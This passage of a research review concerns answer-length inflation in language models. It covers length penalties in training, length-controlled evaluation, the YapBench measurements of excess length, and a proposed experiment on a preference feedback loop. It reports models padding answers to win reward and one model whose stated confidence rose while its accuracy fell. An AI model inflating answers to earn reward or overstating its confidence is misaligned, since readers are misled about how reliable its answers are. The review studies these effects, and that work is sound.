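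Nvidia's report on Nemotron 3 Nano describes a length penalty applied directly to the training reward. Early in training, responses grew quickly, mostly in the reasoning trace, although the reward model judged only the final answer. Nvidia then began comparing the lengths of 16 responses to the same prompt. The response with the shortest trace got half a point more than the one with the longest, and the same rule applied separately to the final answers. The shortest trace and the shortest answer each got another half point if the response's quality score was in the top fifth.

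The comparison stays within one prompt, so a question that needs a long answer isn't at a disadvantage. Verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy, though that figure doesn't separate traces from answers.

*Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that, without a length penalty, visible answers lengthened rapidly while the thinking text hardly changed. Adding a penalty kept the answers shorter. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* rescales the reward, which kept Qwen3-8B's answers at 1,178 tokens while its score on the test prompts rose from 77.2 to 92.8. This improvement was at least comparable to that from ordinary training, which produced answers about a thousand tokens longer, so the extra length apparently contributed little to the score.

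Length-controlled evaluation limits this reinforcement less directly, because it affects training only if developers use it to choose between models or methods. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, as *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a regression for each model predicts the AI judge's preference from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between its answer and a baseline answer. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction when that difference is set to zero. This reduces the benefit of padding, but length can still affect the result. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), one model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29% when only the answer length requested in its instructions changed.

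Users can ask for shorter answers or, where a product has a verbosity setting, turn it down. This only shortens the answers they see themselves, and people who like length can turn the same setting up. Readers' dislike of excess would have a wider effect if it influenced the choices that developers train on. Bharadwaj and colleagues' judges showed some of this dislike when they leaned towards the shorter of two rewritten answers.

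### Whether shorter answers reduce overconfidence

These corrections make answers cheaper to produce and quicker to read, but the trials didn't measure readers' confidence. Results from Lamparth and colleagues suggest that shorter answers can even make a model's overconfidence worse. With their strongest length penalty, the model's average response fell from 204 tokens to 170. On trivia questions, its average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84% while its accuracy fell from 56% to 41%, so the gap between them grew from 24 percentage points to 43. Its stated confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with the AUC falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

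The experiment used one small model and one reward model, and the 95% interval for the lower accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't fall. The model's own confidence rose, but readers might have reacted differently. Still, if accuracy falls by 15 points, readers' confidence has to fall by as much to keep them from becoming more overconfident.

Correcting for length without changing accuracy may do little to lower readers' confidence. Zhao and colleagues' correction cut the average answer from roughly 180 words to 125. In experiments, text beyond the first few dozen words had little clear effect on acceptance, and both averages are well above that. Cutting answers to a single line might lower readers' confidence more, but it would also remove reasons that some readers could check.

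To find out, researchers could show people answers from the same model trained with and without a length correction, and ask how likely each answer is to be right. A useful correction would lower people's confidence mainly in the wrong answers.

### Whether answers are getting longer

There is only weak evidence that newer models write more on simple requests. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) introduces YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short reply: 126 factual questions, 118 requests for one line of code, and 60 unclear or nearly empty messages, such as "42". For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest sufficient reply and counted how many more characters each model used in its visible answer. A model's overall score is the average of its median extra characters for the three kinds of prompt.

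When asked to name the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo replied only "Jupiter". Gemini 3 Pro also gave the planet's diameter, its mass and the number of Earths that would fit inside it.

Among the 57 models with known release dates, the correlation between date and excess length was 0.21. Borisov and colleagues interpret this as a mild upward trend, but a rough 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.45, so there may be no trend at all. OpenAI's models, listed here in order of release, became wordier and then more concise:

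| Extra characters | Overall | Unclear messages | Factual questions | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 23 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51 | 44 | 28 | 82 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 253 | 79 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-4o | 167 | 58 | 49 | 396 |
| GPT-4.1 | 168 | 93 | 84 | 328 |
| GPT-5 | 101 | 273 | 9 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 87 | 190 | 50 | 21 |

Most of the early rise came from requests for code. On factual questions, the typical excess for these models was at most 84 characters, or about 14 words.

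All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers tested them without the standing instructions that chat products usually add. The test also can't show whether explanations of difficult answers have grown longer, which matters more for readers who can't check them. Even a clear rise in length wouldn't establish a feedback loop, because developers could have changed the training data, the method or the intended audience. A loop could also exist while length fell, if strong pressure to keep answers short outweighed it.

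### An experiment that could detect a loop

To detect a loop, researchers would have to change the answer length people are used to and then measure how that affects the next model. They could randomly assign 1,200 people to use one of two chatbots for eight weeks. Both chatbots would give the same answers and reasons, but one would average 60 words per answer and the other 180. Participants would record their use of other chatbots, because that use could dilute the difference between the groups.

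Before, during and after the eight weeks, all participants would judge 48 test answers, half short and half long, with the lengths assigned at random. Half of the answers at each length would be wrong. Participants would estimate the probability that each answer is right and choose between pairs of answers. A person's response to length is their average confidence in the long answers minus their average confidence in the short ones. If exposure strengthens this response, it should grow more among people with the wordier chatbot.

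If ratings vary as much as assumed for the factorial experiment, about 400 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. Starting with 600 per group would allow for dropouts, since Akbulut and colleagues lost about 10% of their participants in only five days.

The researchers would then measure the gain directly by training two copies of one model in the same way, each on one group's choices between paired answers. The groups' chatbots differed by 120 words in answer length, so if the two copies averaged 100 and 130 words, the gain would be 30/120, or 0.25. If nothing limited the growth in length, a gain of that size would make the lasting effect of readers' original taste a third larger than without the loop.

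Repeating the process would show whether the gain persists. Each group would use the model trained on its own choices, then judge new pairs for the next round. In a comparison condition, people who had never used the study's chatbots would supply the choices in each round. If answers kept getting longer in that condition too, the cause would be the training procedure rather than a change in the readers.

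The experiment could also test whether learning which answers were right weakens the loop. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people to judge a response again after a later event that may be related to it. Half of each group could learn which of the chatbot's answers had been right and then judge them again. If the response to length grew only among people who never found out, the loop would depend on answers that readers can't check.
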